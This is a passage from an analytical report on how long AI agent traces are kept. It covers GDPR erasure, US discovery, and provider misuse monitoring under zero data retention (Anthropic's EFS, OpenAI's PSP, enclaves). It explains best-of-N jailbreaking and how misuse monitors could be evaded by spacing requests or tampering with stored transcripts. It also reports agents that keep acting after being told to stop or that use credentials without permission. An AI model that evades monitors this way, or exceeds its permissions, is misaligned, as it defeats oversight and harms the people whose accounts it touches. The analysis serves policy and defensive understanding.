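People can ask for a copy of their data (Article 15) and for its deletion (Article 17). An organisation normally has one month to respond, or up to three in complex cases. When it answers an access request, it can redact parts of a trace to protect trade secrets and other people's privacy, but it can't withhold everything for those reasons.

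The right to erasure applies, for example, when the organisation no longer needs the data, or when someone withdraws the consent its use depended on. But an organisation may keep data that it needs to comply with a duty under EU or national law, or for the "establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims".

Encrypted reasoning makes both rights hard to honour. The software company can't read the text, so it can't search it for a client's name. It could delete every encrypted item from the runs in which the client's letters appeared, but it couldn't tell him what information about him those items contained.

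### Who answers for a consumer agent

A request has to go to the right organisation. The GDPR places most duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf under a contract, and must delete or return the data when the service ends. These roles do not match the AI Act's roles of provider and deployer. The same company can be a controller for one use of a trace and a processor for another.

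| Who uses the agent | Controller for the task | Controller for the AI company's own uses, such as training |
|---|---|---|
| A private person planning a dinner party | Often nobody, because of the exemption for household activities | The AI company |
| The accountant, with a consumer subscription | The accountant | The AI company |
| The accountant, through the software company | The accountant, with the software company as her processor | Whichever company decides on that use |
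| The bookkeeper, with an agent her employer supplies | The employer | Whichever company decides on that use |

The first row leaves a gap for third parties. Meta's agent Muse can remember a dinner guest's dietary restrictions, which might reveal an illness or a religion. The hostess has no GDPR duties towards her guest as long as the activity stays purely personal. The GDPR still applies to Meta because it supplies the agent, so the guest can turn to Meta. But he would first have to learn that his friend uses Muse.

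The accountant in the second row is a controller because she uses the agent for her practice, even if she has an ordinary consumer subscription. If the AI company handles her clients' data on her behalf, she needs a processor contract, which consumer terms may well not include. She would also have to rely on whatever deletion settings the consumer product offers.

One task can involve several controllers and processors, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that they have no shared mechanism for combining their evidence. The accountant's promise to delete her client's data therefore covers the software company and Grafana Labs if both work on her instructions, but it may not cover copies that the model's provider keeps for its own safety checks.

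### An erasure request during a dispute

Suppose the client whose tax letter the agent misfiled leaves the accountant. He demands that she pay the penalty and delete everything her agent stored about him. The software company keeps traces for 90 days, so the relevant ones still exist. He appears in 40 runs, three of which concern the tax letter.

1. **Check the ground for erasure.** The accountant no longer works for him, so she no longer needs most of the data for its original purpose. His request is valid on its face.
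2. **Apply the exception.** She needs evidence to answer his claim. The exception covers data only to the extent that the claim makes it necessary, which here means the three runs, the instructions in force at the time, and her approvals. It doesn't cover remarks about his restaurant.
3. **Delete the rest.** She has the software company remove the passages about him from the other 37 runs and tell its monitoring service to do the same. Records she must keep under the money-laundering rules stay in their own file.
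4. **Separate what remains.** The three runs go into a store that neither the agent nor the product engineers can use. If they mention the other client's tax arrears, she hides them in any copy that she hands over.
5. **Set an end date.** She deletes the three runs once the parties settle, or once it is too late to sue. In Germany, the usual limit is three years from the end of the year in which the client learned of his claim.
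6. **Explain.** Within a month, she tells him what she has kept, why, and where he can complain.

At 20 steps a run, the dispute requires only 60 of the 800 steps, so keeping the evidence conflicts with only a small part of the demand to delete everything. The accountant would have a much weaker argument for storing every client's traces for years in case a client sues, because without a specific dispute nobody can say which steps are necessary.

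The GDPR can also help a person who wants a trace preserved. Under Article 18, the client can require a controller to keep data it no longer needs if he needs the data for a legal claim. If he had heard about the mistake on day 20 of a 30-day retention period, he could have stopped the deletion. But the penalty notice arrived after seven weeks, which was too late.

### Agent records in American courts

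In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A company may delete records on a regular schedule until it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. From then on it must preserve what is relevant, and courts can penalise it for losing evidence. Law firms therefore advise companies both to delete records and to keep them. Jakubowski (2026), in *AI Security And Access Controls*, recommends short retention windows and automated deletion but warns that missing audit logs can leave a company unable to defend itself. A company can follow both pieces of advice if it can quickly suspend deletion of the records a dispute concerns.

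#### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can also impose a much wider hold. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by news publishers in New York, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had deleted the chat or a privacy law called for its deletion. OpenAI said it did not affect business customers with zero data retention. Arnold & Porter's *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees’ AI Agents* (2026) cites the order as a sign that courts already treat AI logs as potential evidence.

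The hold on new data lasted about four and a half months. In October 2025, Judge Wang approved an agreement that ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, and the publishers could ask it to continue preserving data from particular accounts.

In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. According to OpenAI, the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, so the conversations predated the preservation order. OpenAI presumably still had them because of its ordinary retention practices, which mattered more for the users in that sample than the widely publicized preservation order.

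Judge Stein gave weight to ChatGPT users having submitted their conversations voluntarily. That reasoning fits a session assistant better than a background agent. The accountant's clients, for example, wrote to her, and her agent passed their letters on. Removing their names would also protect them less than it would protect someone who asked ChatGPT for a recipe.

#### Privilege and United States v. Heppner

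Attorney-client privilege lets people keep confidential communications with their lawyers out of court. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither this privilege nor the separate protection for lawyers' preparatory work covered 31 documents that a defendant had generated with a consumer AI tool. Arnold & Porter recount that the judge found the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality under the tool's privacy policy, and that he had given up privilege over his lawyers' advice by entering it into the tool. Jakubowski adds that the defendant had not used the tool at his lawyers' direction.

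Heppner chose what to enter, but a background agent with access to a mailbox may read and summarise a lawyer's email without the user deciding anything about that message. One could argue that the user never voluntarily disclosed the email, or that she did so when she connected the mailbox. No court had settled the point when Arnold & Porter wrote about it in November 2026, but the firm considers the risk real. It also notes that a business product with stricter confidentiality terms might better preserve the privilege. Deleting the trace afterwards might not restore it, because the AI company would already have received the advice.

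#### What the other side could ask for

Suppose the client with the penalty could sue the accountant in an American court. Her emails and calendar would be obvious targets. Arnold & Porter explain why his lawyers might want the agent's own records as well:

- The agent's memory combines information from many accounts. It might show that the agent had noted the new deadline and later overwritten it.
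- A morning briefing shows what the accountant could have known that day. If it listed the letter as "routine correspondence", she had at least a chance to ask about it.
- An approval record shows what the agent told her, what she authorised and when.

These records could help either side. The lack of any alert about the deadline would support her claim that she didn't know, but it might also support his claim that she relied on the agent too much. The records would also contain private matters unrelated to the case. In the law firm's example, a briefing ranks a client's deadline next to a child's medical appointment, so the lawyers have to redact the document line by line or argue about how much of it to hand over.

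A party must produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". If the bookkeeper had used her personal agent for work, the accountant might have the emails it sent, but its instructions, drafts, memory and approvals would be in the bookkeeper's private account. Workplace policies that give an employer rights over business data on personal devices might extend the employer's control to that account. The bookkeeper could then face a search of records that also cover her family and finances. Raw reasoning is harder to obtain, because neither woman can produce text that the AI company withholds from its customers.

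Even with a complete record, people could dispute what happened. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software company JFrog, propose signed records that link an agent's sessions to their results. They acknowledge that a valid signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is complete or its claims are true. A signed trace could still contain an unfaithful explanation.

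### Which conflicts remain

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is mostly compatible with the GDPR's duty to delete. The minimum in Articles 19 and 26 applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and Article 12 leaves the provider considerable freedom over what to log. A company could keep six months of tool names, times and approvals, with codes in place of clients' names, and delete the reasoning earlier unless it needed the reasoning to oversee that particular system. The financial rules also create little conflict, because they specify which records to keep and for how long.

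It is harder to decide how long to keep traces for investigating failures that nobody has foreseen. "Investigating agent errors" is a specific enough purpose, but it does not establish when a company should delete the traces. A provider could cite Anthropic's April incident to defend keeping them for four months, but the next failure might take a year to come to light.

Two people can also have opposing interests in the same passage. Suppose the agent confuses two clients with the same surname and tells the tax office that one owes the other's arrears. The client it wrongly reported needs the trace to prove the mistake, but the real debtor wants it deleted. Redacting the debtor's details would remove the evidence of the mix-up. The exception for legal claims probably allows the accountant to keep the passage, so the debtor's information stays on file because of someone else's dispute.

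A better retention policy is least likely to resolve the conflict between American and European courts. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law, so it doesn't cover an order from a New York judge. A company could rely on the exception for legal claims instead, but it would have to show that the data was necessary for the claim. That is plausible for conversations in which ChatGPT reproduced a newspaper article, but much less plausible for every chat that European users deleted during those months, which the May 2025 order could have covered whatever their subject.

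## Safety monitoring when the provider may not read the data

Businesses ask for zero data retention (ZDR) partly because a provider that stores none of their conversations has nothing to hand over to a court. But this also leaves the provider with no conversations to search when it suspects that somebody is using its model for an attack. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on whether they could offer their most capable models under ZDR. By November both were offering some customers a compromise in which software searches the conversations for signs of misuse but the provider's staff can't read them.

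### Anthropic's 30-day rule

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required organisations to give up ZDR to use its new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, even when customers used the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models under this rule, and by 9 November the list had grown to six. An organisation can't have ZDR in any workspace with access to one of them, but it can keep ZDR for older models. According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Anthropic said it would not impose a similar requirement on its latest Opus model.

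Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are invisible in a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Suppose a filter blocks each variation with a probability of 99.5%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 variations gets past it is

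$$1 - 0.995^{300} \approx 0.78$$

or about 78%. A filter that checks each request and then discards it starts afresh every time. Software that could see all 300 requests together would have little trouble recognising the attempt.

Anthropic also mentions state espionage and data extortion. In September it described an operation against roughly 50 organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), an AI agent in that operation handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

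Under the June rule, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled procedure, for example after an automated system flags something, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic still expected the policy to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a company report that Metz quotes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The report also described a risk to the business, especially if competitors did not follow.

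### The objections and OpenAI's offer

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* later described its customers' complaints. A company that lets a new vendor store sensitive data has to notify its own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Many regulated companies also restrict who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or reports on drug safety, and their own staff already have the training and clearance to handle it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) concludes that customers objected to who did the reviewing, not to review itself.

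That conclusion rests on Anthropic's account of its talks with more than 100 customers, mostly large organisations with their own security departments. They include every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Anthropic does not report consulting the people whose letters and records those organisations handle. A patient whose illness appears in a drug safety report, for example, might well also object to the review.

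As Anthropic had feared, a competitor took a different approach. On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it said would let it keep offering ZDR for its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the announcement with Anthropic's rule. Microsoft was an early tester, according to Punto Informatico's *Private Safety Processing*.

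Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. In the meantime it let eligible customers use the Fable models with ordinary ZDR for their own internal applications. This exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument, in the same announcement, that effective detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time". Anthropic may have judged that the customers it selected were unlikely to attack anybody. But attackers can still steal a trustworthy customer's credentials, and Anthropic cited this danger as one reason for watching traffic over time.

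### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose the software company behind the accountant's agent runs it on Fable 5.2 through Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, and qualifies for EFS with all its options switched on.

1. **Transfer.** After the agent has read a client's letter and the model has responded, the system moves the input and output to the software company's own cloud storage. It then promptly deletes the temporary copy.
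2. **Lock.** The company encrypts the stored text with its own key. It also decides which of its staff may open the files and keeps a log of who does.
3. **Scan.** Anthropic's software, which Amazon operates in this case, looks for patterns in a rolling window of traffic. It searches for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.
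4. **Report.** If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists its contents as the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, among other details. It contains no prompts or responses.
5. **Investigate.** The company's security staff use the identifiers to find the transcripts, read them and report back to Anthropic.

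Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the transcripts. Neither its employees nor Amazon's may review the text, and Anthropic promises not to train models or classifiers on it. Google's cloud works much the same way. Microsoft's did not yet support EFS when the beta opened.

Anthropic has disclosed less about the timing of the scans. Jon Turow, its head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the software would do occasional 15-minute scans, which does not specify the interval between them. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic had not revealed the length of the rolling window either, and that an attacker might avoid detection by spacing out requests. For example, if the software flagged a pattern only after three suspicious requests within 30 days, an attacker who sent one every 16 days would never have more than two in the window.

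Customers still have to keep the text for 30 days, according to Metz. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* had reported in September that customers could apply their own retention policies. Perhaps they can if they want to keep the text longer.

Customers also choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. A customer that stored its data in its own cloud but did not choose fully automated review would presumably still have to accept review by Anthropic's staff in some cases.

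An AI provider's software can still read a customer's data when the customer holds the encryption key. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)* explains how such keys work for chats and files in Claude. The customer creates a key in its own cloud account and lets Anthropic use it, and the cloud provider's audit log records every operation with the key. The customer can see from the log when Anthropic used the key, but not what the software then did with the readable text.

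### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI already checks individual requests from ZDR customers for misuse. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), PSP extends these checks across related requests. The extended checks are meant to catch attackers who probe the company's safeguards repeatedly or disguise a threat as routine research, and agents that continue to act after being told to stop. Suppose the accountant tells her agent on Monday not to write to a certain client, and on Wednesday it sends him a polite reminder. Software could recognise the problem only by comparing the email with Monday's instruction.

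Customers who keep ZDR must set up storage that they control, where OpenAI's automated systems analyse the text. OpenAI also announced an option in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. It says its staff have no copy of those keys.

When the system finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity, and uses them to decide whether to take action against the customer. A customer who disputes the alert can look up the conversation in its own records and choose to send OpenAI the relevant parts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about false alarms beyond this right to appeal.

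OpenAI began rolling out PSP in September. It did not say in its announcement how often the software scans, or whether it runs on OpenAI's computers or the customer's. If it runs on OpenAI's, text that the customer has just stored has to go back to OpenAI in readable form.

| | Anthropic's June rule | EFS with all options | PSP with ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer | The customer |
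| Who controls the keys | Anthropic by default, eligible customers on request | The customer | The customer |
| What scans it | Anthropic's automated systems | Anthropic's software, which the cloud provider runs on Bedrock and Google's cloud | OpenAI's automated systems |
| Frequency | Not stated | Occasional 15-minute scans | Not stated |
| What the provider learns | It can open flagged text | An alert and metadata | Category and severity |
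| Who may read flagged text | A few approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |

### Enclaves and remote attestation

A ban on reading conversations works only if people obey it. A program normally needs unencrypted text, so whoever administers the computer could in principle copy the text from its memory. In an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, the processor encrypts and isolates the memory a program uses so that the operating system and the administrator can't read it.

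The customer also needs to know which program is running inside. Remote attestation answers that question before the customer sends anything:

1. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the program, called a measurement.
2. The chip signs the measurement with a key that traces back to its manufacturer.
3. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of an approved version, such as one that outside experts have inspected.
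4. If they match, the customer's computer encrypts the text so that only this enclave can read it.

If an engineer added code to the program to save every conversation, the measurement would change and the customer's computer would refuse to connect. A matching measurement shows only which program is running, so someone still has to inspect the program to establish that it protects the text.

Meta's WhatsApp is a working example. Its messages are end-to-end encrypted, so Meta's servers can't read them, but a model needs readable text to summarise a conversation. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that does this work in enclaves, using AMD's and Nvidia's confidential computing hardware. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes from the audit that developers must measure all critical data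 and never trust unmeasured data. Suppose an enclave measured its program but then loaded a settings file without checking it. The measurement would still be correct even if somebody had changed the settings to send a copy of each message elsewhere.

Enclaves also move some trust to other parties. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that users still depend on the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse.

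Anthropic did not mention enclaves or attestation when it announced EFS, which relies on the customer's storage, keys and access policies. OpenAI did not mention them when it announced PSP in August either, but there are signs that it is moving toward using them. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses confidential computing and remote attestation as ways to support safety checks without routine human access. It lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties.

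Software updates can bring the two aims into conflict even with good hardware. Every new version of the safety software has a new measurement. A provider that discovers a new kind of attack wants to update its software within hours, while a careful customer wants an expert to inspect the new version first. Publishing the code for inspection would also help attackers find what it misses.

#### Private inference

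PSP protects conversations from OpenAI's staff after the model has responded. Private Inference uses confidential computing and is meant to hide them from OpenAI while the model is working. OpenAI began a closed test with a small group of businesses in November. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and responses stay encrypted in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". The company had not yet disclosed the technical design, the participating customers or a launch date, according to *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (IT之家).

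OpenAI presents Private Inference and PSP as parts of one package for businesses. If they work together as described, the misuse-detection software would also have to run inside the protected environment, because OpenAI could not read the text anywhere else. A customer could then check which safety software reads its conversations, provided that OpenAI includes that software in the measurement. Under the August announcement, customers who use PSP alone have to trust OpenAI about which software reads their conversations.

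### Exceptions in the fine print

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models after notifying them in writing. Its developer documentation describes two arrangements that can then apply.

| Arrangement | What OpenAI may keep | Who at OpenAI may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Private Retention with PSP, formerly "Eyes Off" | Customer content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages | Nobody, unless the law requires human review |
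| Safety Retention | Content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation | Human reviewers |

OpenAI can impose Safety Retention if this is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". The documentation gives no comparable condition for Private Retention. A business that chose OpenAI for ZDR could therefore receive a letter ending ZDR for the model it uses, although it would have notice and could switch to another model.

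The exception for legally required review also raises the question of who can decrypt the logs. In August OpenAI promised that customers would control the keys to text stored on its infrastructure, but the documentation's summary of Private Retention mentions only encryption, not who controls the keys. OpenAI can arrange a human review without the customer's help only if somebody there has a way to decrypt the logs. Otherwise, the exception has little practical effect unless the customer cooperates. OpenAI refers customers to an appendix of its technical white paper for more information.

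Both arrangements cover only a few of OpenAI's developer services, including the main one. They do not cover OpenAI's agent objects, so a company that lets OpenAI host its agent can use neither these arrangements nor ZDR.

Under the standard policy for its covered models, Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. It can also change or withdraw the temporary zero data retention (ZDR) exemption for Fable models, for instance in response to misuse. OpenAI's existing exception for suspected child sexual abuse images applies under both ZDR and Private Retention, because US law requires the company to report such material.

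A court can also order disclosure of the customer's copy. The order would presumably go to the software company, which now holds 30 days of conversations. The company would then need a lawyer to respond, as OpenAI's lawyers did when news publishers demanded ChatGPT logs.

### Does the compromise deliver both privacy and safety?

Anthropic describes EFS as combining the privacy of ZDR with advanced safeguards against misuse, and OpenAI makes a similar claim for PSP. Both designs are clearly more private than Anthropic's June rule, because the provider's staff are no longer among the people who might read a client's letter, but they can be less private than ordinary ZDR.

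In an earlier example, the software company deleted its transcripts after 14 days. With ordinary ZDR at the provider and no other copies of the trace, the illness of the client who wrote to his accountant about his chemotherapy would stay in the record for 14 days. EFS would require the company to keep the text for 30 days, so $T_{\text{exposure}}$ would rise from 14 to 30. The time available for review, $T_{\text{review}}$, would rise by the same amount because the company's own staff can read this copy, but the client would have no say in whether the extra review time justified the longer exposure.

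Software also has to read his letter to find out that it is harmless. The companies can reply that an automated scan is very different from a curious employee, and the contextual integrity view of privacy gives this reply some support. If the scan produces no alert, nobody learns anything about the illness from it. When there is an alert, even its category can reveal sensitive information. For example, a provider might learn something about a drug company's unannounced project from a series of biological alerts.

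#### A dishonest or careless customer

These designs send the evidence to the customer, which works well if an outsider has stolen the customer's credentials but badly if the customer is the attacker. A criminal business that received a Safety Case would learn which of its transcripts had attracted attention and could change its methods. The business also controls the storage, so it might delete or alter transcripts before the next scan. Neither company explained in its announcement how it would detect this.

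The provider can still act on its own alert, but it has to do so with very little information. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is misusing a model, and the software flags 90% of those customers and 1% of the others. The share of flagged customers who are really misusing the model is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.08$$

or about 8%. A reviewer with the transcripts could often tell the guilty customers from the innocent ones. A provider that sees only a category and a severity must either cut off many innocent customers or ask all of them for an explanation. OpenAI lets customers send it the relevant text, but a dishonest customer can leave out the incriminating parts or refuse.

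The companies can point to other defences besides these scans. OpenAI still checks each interaction and the patterns between them. Anthropic says its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic from customers with the temporary exemption. These checks can stop an attack that looks suspicious in a single request, but they are much weaker against the attacks spread across many requests that Anthropic used to justify the June rule.

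Honest customers may also fail to act on alerts. As Help Net Security notes, a regulated company that adopts EFS has to staff the alert queue itself. A large bank has people for that, but the software company behind the accountant's agent may have eight employees and a shared inbox for security messages. A Safety Case that arrives on a Friday evening could sit there until Monday. Even OpenAI's own responders let a run continue after the alert of 27 June.

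#### An investigation without the content

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the provider to keep the alert. Anthropic has since moved close to OpenAI's position with EFS. Gogia thought OpenAI's design was feasible but would be hard to verify. He also thought that it shifts the burden of investigation to the customer, and that PSP does not replace a company's own investigative records, which OpenAI never claimed it did.

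The customer's staff may be able to judge some alerts better than the provider can. If the accountant's agent downloads 400 client files in one night, the software company can ask her whether she wanted a backup, which Anthropic could not have learned from the transcript.

The provider knows its model and can compare cases across customers. Suppose agents at 20 customers each try once to get into a system they have no permission to use. Each customer has one strange transcript and may treat it as an isolated fault. Anthropic or OpenAI would have 20 alerts in the same category, but would need the customers' help to find out whether the agents made the same mistake in their reasoning. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had transcripts from many runs in one place. If those runs had belonged to 20 businesses with their own storage and keys, the investigators would have needed permission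 from each business before reading them.

The scans also target serious misuse, which is only part of what can go wrong with a background agent. The misfiled letter about the tax deadline involves no weapon, stolen password or forbidden access, so it is unlikely to lead to a Safety Case.

### Whether the stored text includes hidden reasoning

Anthropic describes the stored data as prompts and completions, or as inputs and outputs, and OpenAI describes it as prompts and responses. Neither company specifies in these descriptions whether the data includes the raw reasoning that customers never see.

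If the providers put readable reasoning into the customer's storage, they would reveal text they otherwise withhold. Without that reasoning, the scanning software would lack evidence that helped the monitors in OpenAI's tests.

A system that stores complete prompts might also store the encrypted reasoning that the harness sends back with them. The scanning software would then need access to both the provider's key and the customer's to read that reasoning.

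This matters most after an alert. Suppose a Safety Case leads the software company to a run in which the accountant's agent logged into a client's bank account with a password from an old email. The transcript shows the login, but if it leaves out the reasoning, nobody can check whether the agent thought it had permission, because the customer never received the reasoning and the provider did not keep it. The provider's real-time checks might have processed the reasoning as the model wrote it, but an investigator a week later would have only the results of those checks.

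### Which users are left out

Consumer plans have none of these protections. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that PSP is for eligible business and API customers, and that nothing changes for users of ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, who never had ZDR. Anthropic already retained data from its Free, Pro and Max plans before June. Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* reports that the June policy still applies to people outside enterprise plans who use the most capable models.

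These are the plans individuals use for background agents such as Claude Duet. If the accountant uses a consumer subscription for her practice, her clients' letters go to a provider that stores them and whose staff may in some cases read them. If she uses the software company's agent instead, the same letters might be stored in that company's cloud, encrypted with its own keys. Her clients cannot tell which arrangement applies to them.

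The business design would be hard to extend to consumers unchanged. A bank has a security team that is separate from the employee whose session looks suspicious, but the accountant would receive alerts about her own account. The alerts would help her if a thief had taken over the account, but if she were misusing the model herself, they would let her know she had been detected. Few individuals could also manage encrypted cloud storage and review transcripts.

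Enclaves avoid some of these problems because the provider can run them without asking each user to supply storage. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) examines Meta's private processing of AI conversations and asks whether the makers of stand-alone consumer chatbots can and should adopt the same architecture. It also discusses who is liable for harm when the provider can't read the chats. For a background agent, the answer would have to cover harm to people who never opened the app, such as a client whose bank account the agent entered.

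## Design choices about duration, detail, access and user control

Customer-held keys and enclaves limit who can read a stored trace. Whoever controls a copy still has to decide how long to keep it, how much of the text to store, which staff may open it and what control the user has over it. For the accountant's agent, the software company that built it has to make most of these decisions.

### How long to keep a trace

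A simple model helps to estimate what a longer retention window is worth. Suppose the time between a failure and its discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $d$ days. An undiscovered failure then has the same chance of coming to light tomorrow whether it is a day old or a year old. If the company keeps every trace for $W$ days, the share of failures whose trace still exists at discovery is

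$$S(W) = 1 - e^{-W/d}$$

while the amount of stored text grows in proportion to $W$. The table below is only an illustration. It assumes a mean delay of 45 days and the 120,000 tokens a day estimated earlier for the accountant's agent.

| Window | Failures with a surviving trace | Stored text |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 27% | 1.7 million tokens |
| 30 days | 49% | 3.6 million |
| 90 days | 86% | 10.8 million |
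| 180 days | 98% | 21.6 million |
| 365 days | Over 99.9% | 43.8 million |

Keeping traces for 180 days instead of 30 doubles the share of failures with a surviving trace, but requires storing six times as much data. Extending retention from 180 days to a year doubles the data again and raises that share by less than two percentage points.

The model also gives a best window. Suppose failures occur at a rate of $\lambda$ a day, a surviving trace is worth $V$, and holding one day's worth of text costs $c$ a day in privacy and money. The net benefit per day, $\lambda V S(W) - cW$, is largest at

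$$W^* = d \ln\frac{\lambda V}{c\,d}$$

provided that $\lambda V$ is greater than $cd$. Otherwise the company should keep nothing. Nobody can put a credible price on $V$ or $c$, but the logarithm is informative. Doubling the value of an investigation lengthens the best window by $d \ln 2$, or about 31 days, and doubling the cost to privacy shortens it by the same amount. Two people who disagree by a factor of two about the importance of privacy should therefore disagree by about a month, not by years.

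#### Where the model fails

Real delays probably don't follow an exponential curve, though the dated incidents from 2026, with delays from nine days to about 16 weeks, are too few to test this. Suppose that people find half of all failures after a mean of 5 days and the other half after a mean of 85. The overall mean is still 45 days, but a 30-day window preserves 65% of the traces, which is more than the simple model predicts, and a 180-day window preserves 94%, which is less.

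Some failures are discovered after a fixed delay. If every penalty notice arrives 49 days after the mistake, keeping traces for 50 days preserves all the relevant ones, while keeping them for 48 days preserves none. For that kind of mistake, the company would do better to look up how long the tax office takes to send notices than to fit a curve.

An investigation also takes time. If engineers need a trace for 14 days after they learn of a failure, a 30-day window helps only with failures discovered in the first 16 days, or 30% of them under the original assumptions. Suspending deletion of the relevant traces restores the figure to 49%.

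A company that estimates $d$ from the failures it has found will set it too low, because it can't observe the delay for failures that are never discovered. A new company will set it much too low, because it hasn't existed long enough to see a long delay.

#### What an automatic hold adds

A company can keep suspicious runs for longer than ordinary ones. Suppose a monitor flags a share $q$ of the failures as they happen, along with a share $f$ of all text, most of it harmless. The company keeps flagged text for $H$ days and everything else for $W$. If failures are rare, the results are

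$$S = (1-q)\,S(W) + q\,S(H), \qquad \text{stock} \propto W + f\,(H - W)$$

With $W = 30$, $H = 180$, $q = 0.6$ and $f = 0.02$, the company preserves 78% of the traces it will need and stores 10% more text than it would under a plain 30-day rule. If the monitor catches 30% of the failures instead of 60%, the company preserves 64% of the traces it will need.

These figures optimistically assume that the monitor catches failures people discover late as often as those they discover quickly. Failures discovered late tend to be ones that looked ordinary at the time, so the monitor is likely to miss them too. If it flagged only failures that somebody would have found within 30 days anyway, the hold would leave the share at 49%.

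Some products make a hold difficult. Anthropic, for instance, doesn't let customers exempt a channel or a person from Claude Tag's automatic deletion. To preserve one thread, a customer has to switch off automatic deletion for the whole organisation or copy the transcript out through the Compliance API. Transcripts are deleted after a period of inactivity. A reaction to a message can restart that period if it reaches Claude, but viewing the session does not, so an investigator could be reading a thread in Slack on the day its transcript is deleted.

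A hold also needs its own end date. For an earlier Slack app, Anthropic's *Data retention policy* allows the inputs and outputs of a flagged prompt to be kept for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. If the company kept both for the maximum time, its staff could see during the last five years that a classifier had flagged something, but could not check whether the flag was correct.

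### How much detail to keep

The company can also store less text per step. Suppose the agent's reasoning about the tax letter was: "Tax office letter for Keller. Deadline now Friday. They send lots of these, so routine." Four common approaches would keep different parts of it.

| What the company stores | What remains of the passage | What an investigator can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | All of it | Anything the model didn't write down |
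| Redacted text | "Tax office letter for Client 17. Deadline now [date]. They send lots of these, so routine." | Whether the agent read the right date |
| Structured summary | Type: letter. Decision: routine. Reason: frequent sender. | Whether the agent noticed the deadline at all |
| Full text for risky actions only | Nothing, because filing a letter is not a risky action | Why the agent filed it |

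#### Redaction and its errors

The redacted version above removes a date because many redaction tools do. Medical de-identification, for example, treats dates as identifying details. For the accountant, that would delete the one fact the dispute depends on. She needs a tool that removes a client's birthday but keeps a filing deadline.

Tools for removing personal data also miss some of it. AWS recommends its own filter for removing personal data before storage, but gives no error rate in its guidance. For a related task, checking Duet's outgoing messages, Help Net Security reports that Anthropic expects its checks to miss some sensitive information and flag some harmless messages, again without figures. Stubbs, Kotfila and Uzuner reported that in a 2014 competition to find identifying details in patients' records, only three of ten teams scored above 0.90 on F1, a measure that combines missed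 details with false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Language models have improved so much since then that these scores are a poor guide to current tools.

Even a very good filter can fail over a whole archive. Suppose it catches 99% of the mentions of Keller's name, its misses are independent, and his name occurs 200 times. The chance that it catches all of them is

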